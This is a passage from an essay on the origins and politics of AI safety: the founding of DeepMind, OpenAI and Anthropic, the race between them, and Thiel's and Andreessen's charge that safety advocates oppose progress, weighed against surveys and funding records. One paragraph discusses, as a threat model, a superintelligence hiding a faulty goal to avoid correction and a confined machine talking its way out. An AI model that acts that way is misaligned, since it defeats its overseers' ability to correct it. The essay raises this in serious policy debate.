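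Altman had proposed a rival to Google before the quarrel. In an email to Musk that May, which became public in their later lawsuit, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This was Legg's argument again, except that the careless competitor was now Google, DeepMind's owner. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI at the end of the year as a nonprofit that would share its work. Two years later the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety, gave it $30 million.

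Anthropic's founders then criticized OpenAI in roughly the way OpenAI's founders had criticized Google. Dario Amodei, who had ties to effective altruism, led the development of GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early language models. He thought a billion-dollar deal with Microsoft in 2019 was making the company too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and others tried to persuade the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about fifteen of them started Anthropic, planning to build AI under very tight controls. Amodei had said in an interview that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, of $124 million, according to Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), an essay by the philosopher Émile Torres. Amazon and Google invested billions in 2023.

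### Credit and blame

In a February 2023 tweet, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when AGI was far from respectable, and playing a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

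The Times's reporting confirms the claim about DeepMind, but the claim about OpenAI rests mainly on Altman, who was there when the decision was made but was also teasing a critic in public. Yudkowsky had written two months earlier that, as far as he could remember, he had never met Altman. Any influence on Altman therefore came through Yudkowsky's writing or through DeepMind, whose sale to Google was the reason OpenAI was founded.

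Torres uses the same history to accuse people who warned of extinction of doing more to start the race to build AGI than those who openly wanted to speed it up. Torres also argues that without the "doomers" there might be no race at all. The first charge has considerable support, since every company in the chain from DeepMind to Anthropic had founders or early backers who feared AGI.

The second is harder to believe. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto showed how well a neural network could recognise objects. They auctioned their services, and Google outbid Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind at $44 million. Neither Hinton's breakthrough nor most of the money that followed it came from the Singularity circles. *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's biography, says that by late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind partly because AI had become too mainstream for him. Without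 the Summits, a race would probably have started later, and perhaps among companies that worried less about extinction.

### Would someone else have built it?

The argument for building first assumes that other people are already on their way to AGI. This was least true in 2010, when DeepMind's founders relied on the argument and could find only one investor. By 2015 Altman could point to Google, but Google had bought its most serious AGI project, DeepMind, from people who shared his fears. By 2021 Anthropic could point to OpenAI. The existence of each company gave the founders of the next one stronger evidence that someone would build AGI anyway.

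In 2026 the assumption is much stronger, at least for any one company. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a very strong model at the start of 2025, although it had less computing power than its American competitors. *FP! Week In Review #41*, a pro-technology newsletter, judged in 2026 that the Chinese model Kimi was at about the level of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, others would carry on. But followers might not get as far without a leader to copy, because catching up is easier than going first.

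It also does not show what would happen if governments stopped everyone together. The same newsletter reported that New York State had imposed a year's moratorium on new, very large data centres, and suggested that Chinese AI companies would be delighted. That is a reasonable objection to one state acting alone. Mallaby, who visited China in March 2026, was surprised to find that people working in AI there cared about safety, and he favours something like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI. The founders mostly treated it as a fact that nobody can stop AI, but it is a forecast that such agreements will fail.

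### Can a careful leader slow down?

Being first helps only if the careful company can use its lead to take precautions. DeepMind tried to secure that freedom in advance. Hassabis thought independence was the best protection, but he needed money and sold to Google. The sale was on condition that nobody used the technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversaw any AGI. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. The new ethics board first met in August 2015, in a conference room outside Musk's office, and within months Musk was helping to start a competitor. Hassabis later spent years trying to separate DeepMind from Google, but failed.

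OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. OpenAI would have to judge for itself which projects were close and safe enough. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, disclosed in the lawsuit with Musk and reproduced by Willison (2026), Altman said he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Deterring rivals this way can protect a company's lead, but it requires the company to move faster.

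ChatGPT came out the next month. Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is war", and Google merged its two AI laboratories to catch up. By June 2026, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he was describing "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worrying about a race to the bottom on safety. He was now asking for regulation, having once expected that staying ahead would allow him to be careful.

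Anthropic's experience in 2026 is more mixed. It held back the general release of Mythos, a model that could break into almost any computer system. Mallaby told Ferriss that the Trump administration, which had initially opposed regulating AI, then effectively took over the decision about who could use it. So a leading company can limit who gets a dangerous model, and a frightened government can step in quickly. But restricting access does not pause development, and Anthropic released a new flagship model that same year. When Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use the company's systems for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

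Mallaby concludes that the head of an AI company has little power to make the world safe, because two careful companies cannot make up for eight careless ones. Legg would have answered that only the first powerful AGI counts. That answer depends on a hard takeoff. If one machine pulls far ahead of everything else within weeks, its makers' care may decide the outcome, but they will have very little time to notice and slow down. If progress is gradual, as Goertzel expected and Mallaby still expects, they will have more time, but their competitors, who by Bostrom's estimate are only a few months behind, will have time to catch up. A safe first machine would then share the world with less safe ones that arrived soon afterwards, unless it or a government stopped them.

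## The charge that AI safety is hostile to progress

People who want a government to stop the race to AGI face the accusation that they are enemies of technology. Two investors have pressed it hardest. Thiel had earlier helped fund both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind. Marc Andreessen co-wrote an early web browser and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

### Thiel on stagnation and world government

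Thiel first complains that technology has moved too slowly. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, recorded in October 2024, he said that the "world of bits" had progressed greatly since the 1960s and the "world of atoms" much less. The flying cars and supersonic travel that people expected never came, and young adults have a harder time than their parents did at the same age. He guessed that a hundred times as many people have PhDs as in 1924, which would make the average researcher 99 per cent less productive even if science still advances at the same rate.

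He offered several explanations. As a libertarian he blamed regulation, and said that if the FDA had regulated video games the way it regulates drugs, everyone would still be playing Pong. He also suggested that schools might be failing to produce scientists, or that earlier generations might have made all the easy discoveries. But he thought fear was the most important explanation. He said that after nuclear weapons, people came to see science as a trap, and felt that going slowly might be better than "racing towards Armageddon". *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (Cannon, 2025) summarises a later interview in which Thiel traced the stagnation to anxiety about growth, which had made people averse to risk and led to regulatory barriers since the 1970s. The figures do not show that fear is the cause, since a shortage of easy discoveries would also make researchers less productive.

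Thiel saw some truth in the warnings about nuclear war, engineered viruses, the environment and AI-guided weapons. He wondered whether a world with faster technology would already have destroyed itself, and whether Kennedy and Khrushchev would get through the Cuban missile crisis every time if it were replayed. He also thought the effective altruists were "winning the argument" in Silicon Valley's debate about AI.

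Thiel then added a danger he thought was as big as any of these, a totalitarian world government. If a technology could end the world, frightened people will want it stopped everywhere, and only a world government could do that. If that government were totalitarian, nobody could ever undo it, because no other country would be left to resist it. Thiel, a Christian, calls the technological catastrophe Armageddon and the world government the Antichrist, the tyrant of biblical prophecy, and he wants a narrow path between them.

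Without the theology, this is close to the "crunch" that Bostrom described in 2002. He and Thiel disagree about whether governments can temporarily restrict a dangerous technology without causing a crunch.

Thiel draws his historical evidence from the atomic age. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay for the religious magazine First Things, he and Sam Wolfe write that after Los Alamos "the world sought the means to end science". They cite a 1946 propaganda film, "One World or None?", that demanded worldwide control of atomic energy, and they quote Robert Oppenheimer agreeing that peace required world government. But they say the Cold War halted the project for a time. In eighty years of nuclear weapons, rival states have signed treaties but have not formed a world government, even though the danger was obvious to everybody. Thiel could reply that an AI treaty would need more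 intrusive policing, since missiles are easier to count than computer programs.

### From San Francisco to Nashville

In September and October 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. According to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), he called critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In the first lecture he described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite, and named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg alongside Yudkowsky. In Gizmodo's fuller quotation, he contrasted this figure with the Antichrist of earlier centuries, who he said would have been an evil scientist like Dr. Strangelove.

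Thiel cited tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as a sign that a world government was already forming, and complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money". Governments built these controls mostly to collect taxes and punish enemies, and fear of technology had little to do with it. The controls do show that international regulation can grow a long way without anyone voting for a world state.

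Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March. Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, reports that at a festival in Aspen on 30 June, Thiel said Pope Leo XIV was inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation. Two weeks later he and Wolfe published a second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*. It is about Pope Benedict XVI and his quarrel with the theologian Hans Küng, and it mentions AI once, in a list of things that frighten the young. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, nevertheless describes it as a portrait of the Antichrist as a regulator who uses fears about AI and the climate to gain power. Thiel makes his case against AI safety in his talks and interviews, not in this essay.

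Thiel's tone hardened that autumn. According to Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, he told the audience in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Two years earlier he had thought the effective altruists were winning on the merits. Seyfferth (2026), in *Peter Thiel lehnt jede KI-Pause ab*, reports that he rejected any pause, called the movement behind Anthropic cult-like and wanted to accelerate as much as possible.

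At about the same time, he softened his original premise. *Peter Thiel*, a summary of his September 2026 interview with the publisher Mathias Döpfner, reports that he had changed his mind "to some extent" about stagnation because people were now debating whether AI was advancing too quickly. On his own view, stopping AI would therefore do more harm, since AI may be what ends the stagnation. The change also makes it harder to treat AI as an ordinary invention. In 2024 he had compared its importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s and dismissed talk of a godlike intelligence as "futuristic transhumanist nonsense".

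Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. That is a reason to check Thiel's claims carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that if everyone who proposes a rule is serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss whether a particular rule is any good.

### Andreessen on the cost of delay

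Andreessen's case is secular and much less fearful. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, he called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that AI is code that people write, own and control, and that evolution has not given it a drive to survive. He asked those who disagreed for a testable hypothesis, and suggested that some of them profited from spreading alarm.

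*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which followed in October, says that a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society has used slogans such as "existential risk". It claims that there is no material problem that "cannot be solved with more technology", citing examples from electric light to vaccines. Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that it is "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing an AI that could have saved them.

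Andreessen's claim about lives, which Yudkowsky and Goertzel had made before him, is true but omits the other half of Bostrom's calculation, the deaths from a failed launch. He can ignore those deaths only if the chance of such a failure is close to zero, so the October manifesto depends on the June essay.

The June essay does not show that the risk is zero. The argument that changed Yudkowsky's mind in 2002 requires only a capable program with a badly chosen scoring rule, not a living machine with a will to survive. The record of electric light and vaccines does not settle the matter either, because technology can be a great benefit overall even if one particular technology is a disaster. People have usually solved the problems their inventions caused, but they could do so only because they survived those problems.

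Some American officials made a similar argument. Vice President JD Vance, a former associate of Thiel's, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Thiel's accusation now applies to the people who run the largest AI projects in America. Tuddenham reports that in September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow the growth of models' abilities so that safety work could catch up, and that Altman and Musk publicly backed him.

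### Three accusations in one

Thiel and Andreessen tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- The people who warn about AI dislike technology by temperament.
- Their arguments would block any powerful technology.
- Their policies would stop progress, whatever their motives.

The founders' history contradicts the charge that AI safety is hostile to progress. Yudkowsky remained enthusiastic about other technologies after he gave up his plan to build a superintelligence, and Bostrom wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence even while he warned about it. Neither man in those years was "a Luddite who wants to stop all science." However, the founders were few, and their enthusiasm is not evidence of the temperament of people who joined later for other reasons.

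Thiel can answer this evidence. Lichtenberg describes the "legionnaires" as people who unwittingly help to build a machinery of control and don't want what it will lead to. If that is the charge, a lifelong lover of technology could be guilty of it, and Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for technology doesn't refute it. Thiel's argument is stronger in this form, but it no longer supports the label "Luddite".

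When the charge is about AI safety policies, the founders' history is no help in judging it. Drug regulators presumably have nothing against medicine, but Yudkowsky thought their caution killed people. Whether a ban on advanced AI would stop progress depends on what it covers, who enforces it, how it ends and whether it spreads to other fields.

Both sides can cite precedents. In the 1970s American activists and regulators made nuclear power so expensive that utilities largely stopped ordering reactors and went on burning coal, which kills far more people. In the same decade most of the world's governments agreed to ban biological weapons, and the biotechnology industry grew up in the years that followed. A restriction on a dangerous technology can therefore also hold back useful ones related to it, as Yudkowsky himself predicted in 2000, but it doesn't have to. AI may be a harder case than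 either, because scientists in many fields now use it. The more their research depends on general AI systems, the more a badly designed limit on those systems would slow it.

### Which other technologies would the same rule stop?

The claim about the movement's arguments is the most interesting of the three. The founders' history does little to answer it, because people can love technology and still reason in a way that would forbid most of it. Andreessen made this accusation against the Precautionary Principle, which holds that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. He wrote that the principle would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire.

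A rule about extinction is much narrower than that. Fire burns down houses and cities, and cars kill more than a million people a year, but neither could plausibly have killed everyone. The rule would still apply to many technologies if even a tiny chance of extinction were enough. Suppose a new way of making vaccines would save a million lives a year but had a very small chance of creating a disease that kills everyone. Fifty years of research would remove the danger, so a government considers a fifty-year ban, which would lead to 50 million deaths that the vaccines would have prevented. The table uses the 8.2 billion people now alive and, for the future, the 100 trillion lives from the earlier example about the timing of superintelligence.

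| Chance that the technology kills everyone | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,200 | 100 million |
| One in a thousand | 8.2 million | 100 billion |
| One in ten | 820 million | 10 trillion |

If only people now alive count, the ban is justified when the risk is above about 0.6 per cent. If future people count as well, a risk of one in two million is enough. Hardly any inventor of something new could rule out a risk that small. The rule would have banned the first atomic test, and similar doubts could be raised about research on viruses, self-replicating machines, or a particle collider that reaches new energies. It would also cover faster computer chips, because they bring every other dangerous technology closer. The critics are therefore right about this version of the argument, since multiplying a tiny probability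 by an enormous future can justify a moratorium on almost anything.

The result is less extreme for permanent bans, because future people would lose the benefits of the vaccine technology too. At a million lives a year for a million years, a permanent ban would cause a trillion deaths, so the risk would have to be above one per cent to justify it. Counting this way makes the loss from a long delay look small, but the loss from never going ahead is very large.

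Thiel's point about world government is a stronger objection to the rule. If a small chance of an irreversible disaster is enough to forbid a technology, it is also enough to forbid a ban that could lead to permanent tyranny. Suppose enforcing the ban brought a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a tyranny, and that this would be as bad as extinction. The ban would then be a thousand times more dangerous than a technology with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Nobody knows the real chance of tyranny, but the rule forbids both the technology and the ban until somebody compares the two risks.

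Most defenders of a ban on superintelligence reply that they never relied on a tiny chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. Even if the chance were one in ten, the expected deaths among people now alive would be 820 million, so the argument doesn't need to appeal to the far future. This is a good reply for people who think the risk is that high, but it doesn't help someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand and wants a ban because the future is so large. That person still has to explain why the vaccines should go ahead.

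Defenders also argue that superintelligence differs in kind from earlier inventions. Engineers made aircraft and reactors safer by studying accidents, which killed some people but left others alive to learn from them. Unlike a crashed aircraft, a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to hide the fault and prevent anyone from building a better version, since its makers would try to change the goal if they noticed. Wiener's warning about machines too fast to interrupt and Vinge's about a confined machine that talks its way out were early versions of this point. By Good's argument, such a machine could also invent other technologies, so its dangers include theirs. This ability to invent is also why the benefits could be so large, and it supports a ban only in combination with the other differences.

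These differences would exempt most of what people usually mean by progress, including drugs, reactors, rockets and almost all software. But AI would not be the only exception. An engineered virus does not plan, but it spreads by itself and might leave no second chance, and the same would be true of self-copying nanomachines if anybody could build them. A consistent defender should accept strict limits on both as well.

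Thiel and Andreessen can accept all of this and still oppose the ban, because they doubt that anyone is about to build the kind of machine the defenders describe. If AI is roughly another internet, or code that will always do what its owners tell it, then engineers can correct its failures as they did with aircraft, and banning it would be as foolish as banning the web in 1998. They would have to defend this view as a prediction about AI, which could be wrong even if they are right about the FDA, nuclear power and the last fifty years.

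## The reply that the objection is to one technology

People in the field usually answer the charge of hostility to technology by pointing to the founders' histories. Yudkowsky had set out to build a superintelligence and Bostrom had co-founded a transhumanist association, which people who dislike technology would be unlikely to do. On this defence, the founders changed their minds about superintelligence but still think as well of vaccines, reactors and rockets as they did before.

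Defenders often add that nobody calls an engineer anti-bridge for refusing to open a bridge that might collapse. The comparison fits researchers who want to build AI carefully. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because they want governments to stop everyone from building it. An engineer who wanted governments to stop all bridge building could not justify that just by saying they like bridges.

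AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* makes a more useful comparison, with the oil industry. Oil companies and environmentalists move in separate social circles, whereas the people who try to make AI safe and the people who try to make it more capable seem to belong to one community. The essay attributes this partly to a shared belief that humanity's long-term goal should be a "technological utopia". If so, the two groups disagree less about the goal than about whether anyone will survive the attempt to reach it.

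### Where Yudkowsky and Soares draw the line

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question "Are you anti-technology?" with "No." They say they publicly support nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the augmentation of human intelligence, and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. They add that if a mad invention endangers only customers who understand the dangers, those customers should decide whether to use it. More's Extropians said much the same about experimenting on oneself.

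Yudkowsky and Soares then go further than a libertarian might. They approve of London burning a great deal of coal to industrialise, even though it gave many people lung cancer, because the standard of living rose for everyone. Most of those Londoners had never agreed to breathe the smoke, so lack of consent cannot be what separates AI from the technologies the two accept. They call the difference "scope". In their view, it is worse to gamble with your customers' lives than with your own, worse again to gamble with bystanders' lives, and worst to gamble with the whole species. They think the gamble is worse still when the field is immature and the odds are awful.

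Yudkowsky and Soares need both the scope of the harm and the poor odds to justify making an exception of AI, since scope alone would rule out any invention with even a tiny chance of killing everyone. Critics dispute the odds, so the answer shows that Yudkowsky and Soares have a consistent view of technology without showing that they are right about AI.

A person who disliked technology would be unlikely to volunteer a defence of coal smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some of these positions to be unpopular with many of their readers, and say they are not trying to win favour. This makes their list more believable than a list of positions everybody likes.

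The objection often extends beyond one technology, since many people who worry about AI also want tight limits on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes superintelligence as the current case of a "fundamental recurring challenge" that also arises with genetic engineering, nanotechnology, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces. Nielsen is an optimist about science and works at a research institute, yet his list includes brain-computer interfaces, which the Extropians hoped for and which are one possible way to augment human intelligence. People who like technology can evidently draw the line in different places, and a critic may fairly ask how many more exceptions they will make.

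### The "technology" bucket error

In *The "technology" bucket error*, Elmore (2023), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubts that anyone needs a general attitude to technology. The term "bucket error" comes from Anna Salamon, who used it for the mistake of treating separate questions as one. In Salamon's example, a girl who wants to be a writer denies that she has misspelled a word because she thinks that someone who cannot spell cannot be a writer. Elmore thinks people do something similar with inventions. A plough, a hair clip, a computer virus and a glucose monitor for diabetics have almost nothing in common except that they draw on human knowledge, so deciding whether technology as a whole is good or bad does little to help people judge the next invention.

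Elmore thinks people who fear technology forget how much the older inventions they now take for granted have improved their lives, and that technical progress as a whole has done more good than harm. But she notices that technology enthusiasts tend to leave out chemical weapons when they list inventions that proved the Luddites wrong. She doubts that restrictions on such weapons have held the world back.

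One reader accepted most of this but still defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb, comparing it to the rule against lying, which has exceptions but leads people to look for strong evidence before making one. The same reader suspected that most people are too pessimistic about new inventions, often while happily using those from ten years ago, and that this pessimism affects their view of AI. Another reader argued that because nobody has an AGI to test, only the history of technology as a whole has enough examples to learn from.

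Elmore's argument doesn't refute the rule of thumb. If nineteen inventions out of twenty have done more good than harm, it is sensible to expect the same of the next one unless there is a reason not to. But many people who want to slow AI down also expect it to do more good than harm. Several of Elmore's readers said so, and one gave the example of a 90 per cent chance of a wonderful future and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who believes this agrees with the optimists about the most likely outcome but thinks the risk of the other is too high. The record of earlier inventions, such as the plough, has no bearing on whether a 10 per cent chance of extinction is tolerable.

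The record of past inventions is also weaker evidence about extinction than it looks, because it can include only inventions that left someone alive to record them. People sometimes told Elmore that the world has never ended before, and she replied that if it had, nobody would be here to look back on it.

Elmore's argument also weakens the defence from biography. If "technology" is not one kind of thing, then lifelong enthusiasm for rockets and nuclear reactors removes at most one reason to distrust someone's judgment about AI, and does not qualify them to judge it.

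### Genetics, freezing, reactors and growth

Enthusiasm for technology costs nothing to profess, so it is worth looking at what people in and around the field tell anonymous surveys, and at what they pay for. LessWrong, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, has surveyed its readers since 2009. The 2016 survey drew some 3,000 responses, though only about half answered any given question on the future. It included these:

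| Opinion among LessWrong readers, 2016 | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Other people genetically modifying their children to prevent disease | 91% | 2% |
| Other people genetically modifying their children to improve them | 74% | 9% |
| Other people genetically modifying their children's looks | 35% | 30% |
| The "end of work" | 81% | 19% |

Ninety-six per cent would consider modifying a child of their own for some reason. Opinion on cosmetic changes was almost evenly divided, but the answers as a whole showed little hostility to technology. In the later 2023 survey, respondents similarly gave an average of 4.6 out of 5 to the statement that genetically modified organisms would make farming more effective.

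Cryonics is a stricter test, because signing up takes money and paperwork. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* counted 47 respondents who had signed up or were finishing the forms. That was nearly two per cent of everyone signed up in the world, and about 50,000 times what the foundation would have expected. The multiple is less impressive than it sounds, because very few people anywhere sign up. Even on LessWrong, the 47 were under three per cent of those who answered, and 28 per cent did not want to be frozen at all.

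The habits of a movement's oldest members are a poor guide to those of newcomers. In an earlier survey, from 2012, about a sixth of the site's veterans had signed up for cryonics and none of the newcomers had, according to *LessWrong and cryonics*. The newcomers were probably not more hostile to cryonics, since they gave it better odds of working than the veterans did. They may simply have had less time to do the paperwork.

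LessWrong's readers are also not the same group as the AI safety movement. In 2016, only 17 per cent of respondents chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity by 2100, fewer than chose engineered pandemics or nuclear war. The respondents were self-selected, and campaigners who came to the subject through politics or their own jobs would mostly not have been on LessWrong. The surveys are good evidence about the circle around the founders and people like them.

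Both camps cite nuclear power. The Roots of Progress, a newsletter that promotes technological progress, praised the engineers whose containment buildings helped to ensure that the accident at Three Mile Island caused no casualties. It blamed the damage to the industry on a review and approval system that gave regulators no reason to weigh costs against benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares, who champion nuclear energy, could probably agree with most of that. But the newsletter favors safety engineering for AI and opposes stopping or pausing development, whereas they want a worldwide ban. Such disagreement about AI despite similar views on nuclear power is what one would expect if the dispute is about AI specifically.

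Funding is the best evidence of the field's attitudes to economic growth. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the AI safety funder that gave OpenAI money in its early years. In Smith's interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that research organisations such as Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. Critics in the AI industry who think fears about AI are overstated have targeted his foundation. If the foundation opposed progress, that would be important evidence about the field.

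In March 2025 the foundation launched a fund to spend at least $120 million over three years on speeding up growth, science and technology. Berger and Reid (2025) complained in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* that even well-intentioned regulation was creating artificial scarcity, raising costs and slowing progress. Half of the money came from one foundation, Good Ventures, and the other donors included Patrick Collison, who helped start the "progress studies" movement. The fund's possible targets included the permits that hold up energy projects and the rules for clinical trials. The concern about clinical trials is similar to Yudkowsky's old complaint about the FDA.

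The foundation had been funding campaigns for more housing since 2015 and for faster science since 2021, and had spent almost $50 million on them before the announcement. Berger and Reid said that politics had created an opening, so the announcement may have been an attempt to look friendly to technology at a convenient moment. But the earlier grants make it hard to believe that the people who fund AI safety research want growth to stop. The grants are weak evidence of what any particular researcher thinks of growth, because a large foundation can run programmes whose staff disagree with one another.

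In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen defend the foundation's funding of both by arguing that safety is itself a kind of progress and a condition for continued innovation, though they concede tensions between the two. This is easier to argue for crash tests and containment buildings than for a ban. A campaigner who wants to stop a technology has to argue that the pause protects more progress than it prevents.

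The two movements also use the same venue. The Roots of Progress Institute chose Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, for its October 2026 conference, which had drawn over 350 people the year before. Its partners included the Foresight Institute, where Bostrom had presented his early work on existential risk. According to the venue's own description, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the organisation behind Lighthaven counts AI safety as part of its mission and has hosted both a fellowship for AI safety researchers and a programme on the science of longevity. Venues host many kinds of groups, so this proves little about anybody's beliefs, but a movement that loathed progress would be unlikely to host a conference promoting it.

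### What a few founders can prove

The claim that AI safety is hostile to technology "by nature" can mean that nobody could fear AI so much without disliking technology in general. One counterexample is enough to refute that, and Yudkowsky is a clear one, since in 2008 he feared AI that much but did not dislike technology in general. The claim can also mean that the field mainly attracts people who dislike technology. The views of a few founders are weak evidence against that, because most of the people who joined later could dislike technology even if the founders did not.

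Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader who has seen none of the founders' writing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a given member of the movement is hostile to technology. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 hostile people would ever publish a plan to build superintelligence as fast as possible, compared with 1 in 50 people who are not hostile. Such a plan is then twenty times as likely to come from someone who is not hostile, so after reading one, the reader should lower the probability that its author is hostile to 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent.

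Suppose a field has 1,000 people. Fifty are early members who all left such documents, which is a generous assumption, and the other 950 joined later and left none. The effect on the estimate for the whole field depends on how much the early members reveal about the later ones.

| How much the early documents reveal about later members | Chance that a later member is hostile | Expected share of the whole field |
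|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 48% |
| A little (they make hostility half as likely, relative to its absence) | 33% | 32% |
| As much as they reveal about their authors | 5% | 5% |

In the first row, the documents are almost conclusive evidence about the people who wrote them but almost no evidence about the movement. The third row would be right only if later members were just like the founders. The truth is probably in between, because the founders' writing recruited many of their successors. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 38 per cent of respondents said they had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's main series of essays. People who read half a million words or more by a technophile are more likely than most people to share some of his tastes, but someone who joined a protest last year may never have heard of him.

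One survey question put to the later members is far more informative than any number of documents from 2000. If 20 per cent of people who are hostile to technology and 80 per cent of everyone else would approve of parents genetically improving their children, the 74 per cent approval on LessWrong in 2016 implies that about a tenth of the respondents were hostile. If 90 per cent of everyone else would approve, the implied share is a little over a fifth. These approval rates are guesses too, and attitudes to genetics are only a rough stand-in for attitudes to technology. A similar survey of the people who now work and campaign on AI safety would be better still.

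No result from such a survey would settle whether AI is dangerous, since people can be right or wrong about superintelligence whether they love technology or hate it. The movement's origins matter mostly to a reader who cannot judge the arguments and has to decide whose warning to take seriously. People who object to every invention would object to AI whether or not it was dangerous, so their warning is little evidence that it is. A warning from people who wanted to build it themselves deserves more attention.

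However, Yudkowsky was previously alarmed about nanotechnology. He did not want to ban it, so the episode is not evidence that he is hostile to technology. But it is a reason to discount his predictions of doom somewhat, since someone who likes technology can still be too ready to believe that an invention will kill everyone.

### Converts, credentials and campaigners who dislike technology

Former believers sometimes become the fiercest opponents of what they once believed, so an ex-Singularitarian could be an especially determined Luddite. In the invented example, suppose that one enthusiast in ten turned against technology altogether over the following 25 years. The chance that the author of such a plan is hostile to technology today would then rise from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. An old document is therefore weaker evidence of its author's current views, but in this example it keeps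 most of its value.

Converts also tend to be fierce about the particular thing they gave up. A former smoker may lecture smokers and still drink wine. The founders' statements after they changed their minds are therefore better evidence of their views on technology than their earlier ones. After his own change of mind, Yudkowsky attacked slow drug approval in 2008 and defended industrialisation on the book's website. His conversion gives more reason to doubt his confidence than his motives. He was sure that superintelligence would be good, then became sure that it would be fatal, and he may be too sure now.

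Another suspicion is that campaigners cite their pro-technology past to make their demands for regulation more credible. A lobbyist for almost any restriction could benefit from professing a love of technology, which is a good reason to discount statements that campaigners make today to investors and officials. This reason does not apply to the documents of 1999 and 2000, because Yudkowsky wrote them to recruit people to build a superintelligence and was not advocating a ban at the time.

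The pro-technology past of Yudkowsky and Soares hurts them with some audiences. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses them of hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind their concern about safety. The two men are open about their transhumanism, and list cryonics and the augmentation of human intelligence among the things they publicly champion. But the same past that may reassure an investor in San Francisco alarms readers who find human enhancement sinister. If Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen their views for effect, they would probably have left out cryonics.

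The defence from origins is least useful to campaigners who do not want it. Elmore noted in 2023 that some people were wary even of AI that worked perfectly, because they distrusted social change and feared that more convenience and artificiality would cut people off from their humanity. In *Robot Wars*, a *Guardian Weekly* feature, Lamont (2024) included Yudkowsky in a growing band of "neo-luddite experts", alongside workers worried about their future. The label is wrong for Yudkowsky, but a worker about to lose their job to a machine may accept it proudly and see no reason to apologise for opposing a technology that does harm.

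The 2016 LessWrong survey shows how much these allies differ. Economists use "the Luddite fallacy" for the belief that machines cause lasting mass unemployment, and 69 per cent of respondents did not think it was a fallacy. Most respondents thus shared the Luddites' forecast, but four in five respondents thought the end of work would be a good thing. Their greatest worry was that the rich would keep the proceeds.

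Campaigners who dislike technology have a fair complaint about the defence, because it treats their view as shameful. A person can have good reasons to oppose an invention that takes away a livelihood or makes life worse, and a good argument for a ban is still good when somebody who dislikes computers repeats it. But defenders of the movement cannot use the founders' biographies to vouch for these allies, whose number is likely to grow with the campaign because a mass movement will need people with more common views. As one of Elmore's readers observed, being in favour of technology except for AI is unusual and fits none of the standard political camps.

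The mixture may cause little trouble while everyone is asking for a ban. It would matter if researchers found a way to build a superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky would then have reason to want the ban lifted, but a campaigner who had objected to artificial life all along would want to keep it.

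## The criticism that the movement still wants a transhuman future

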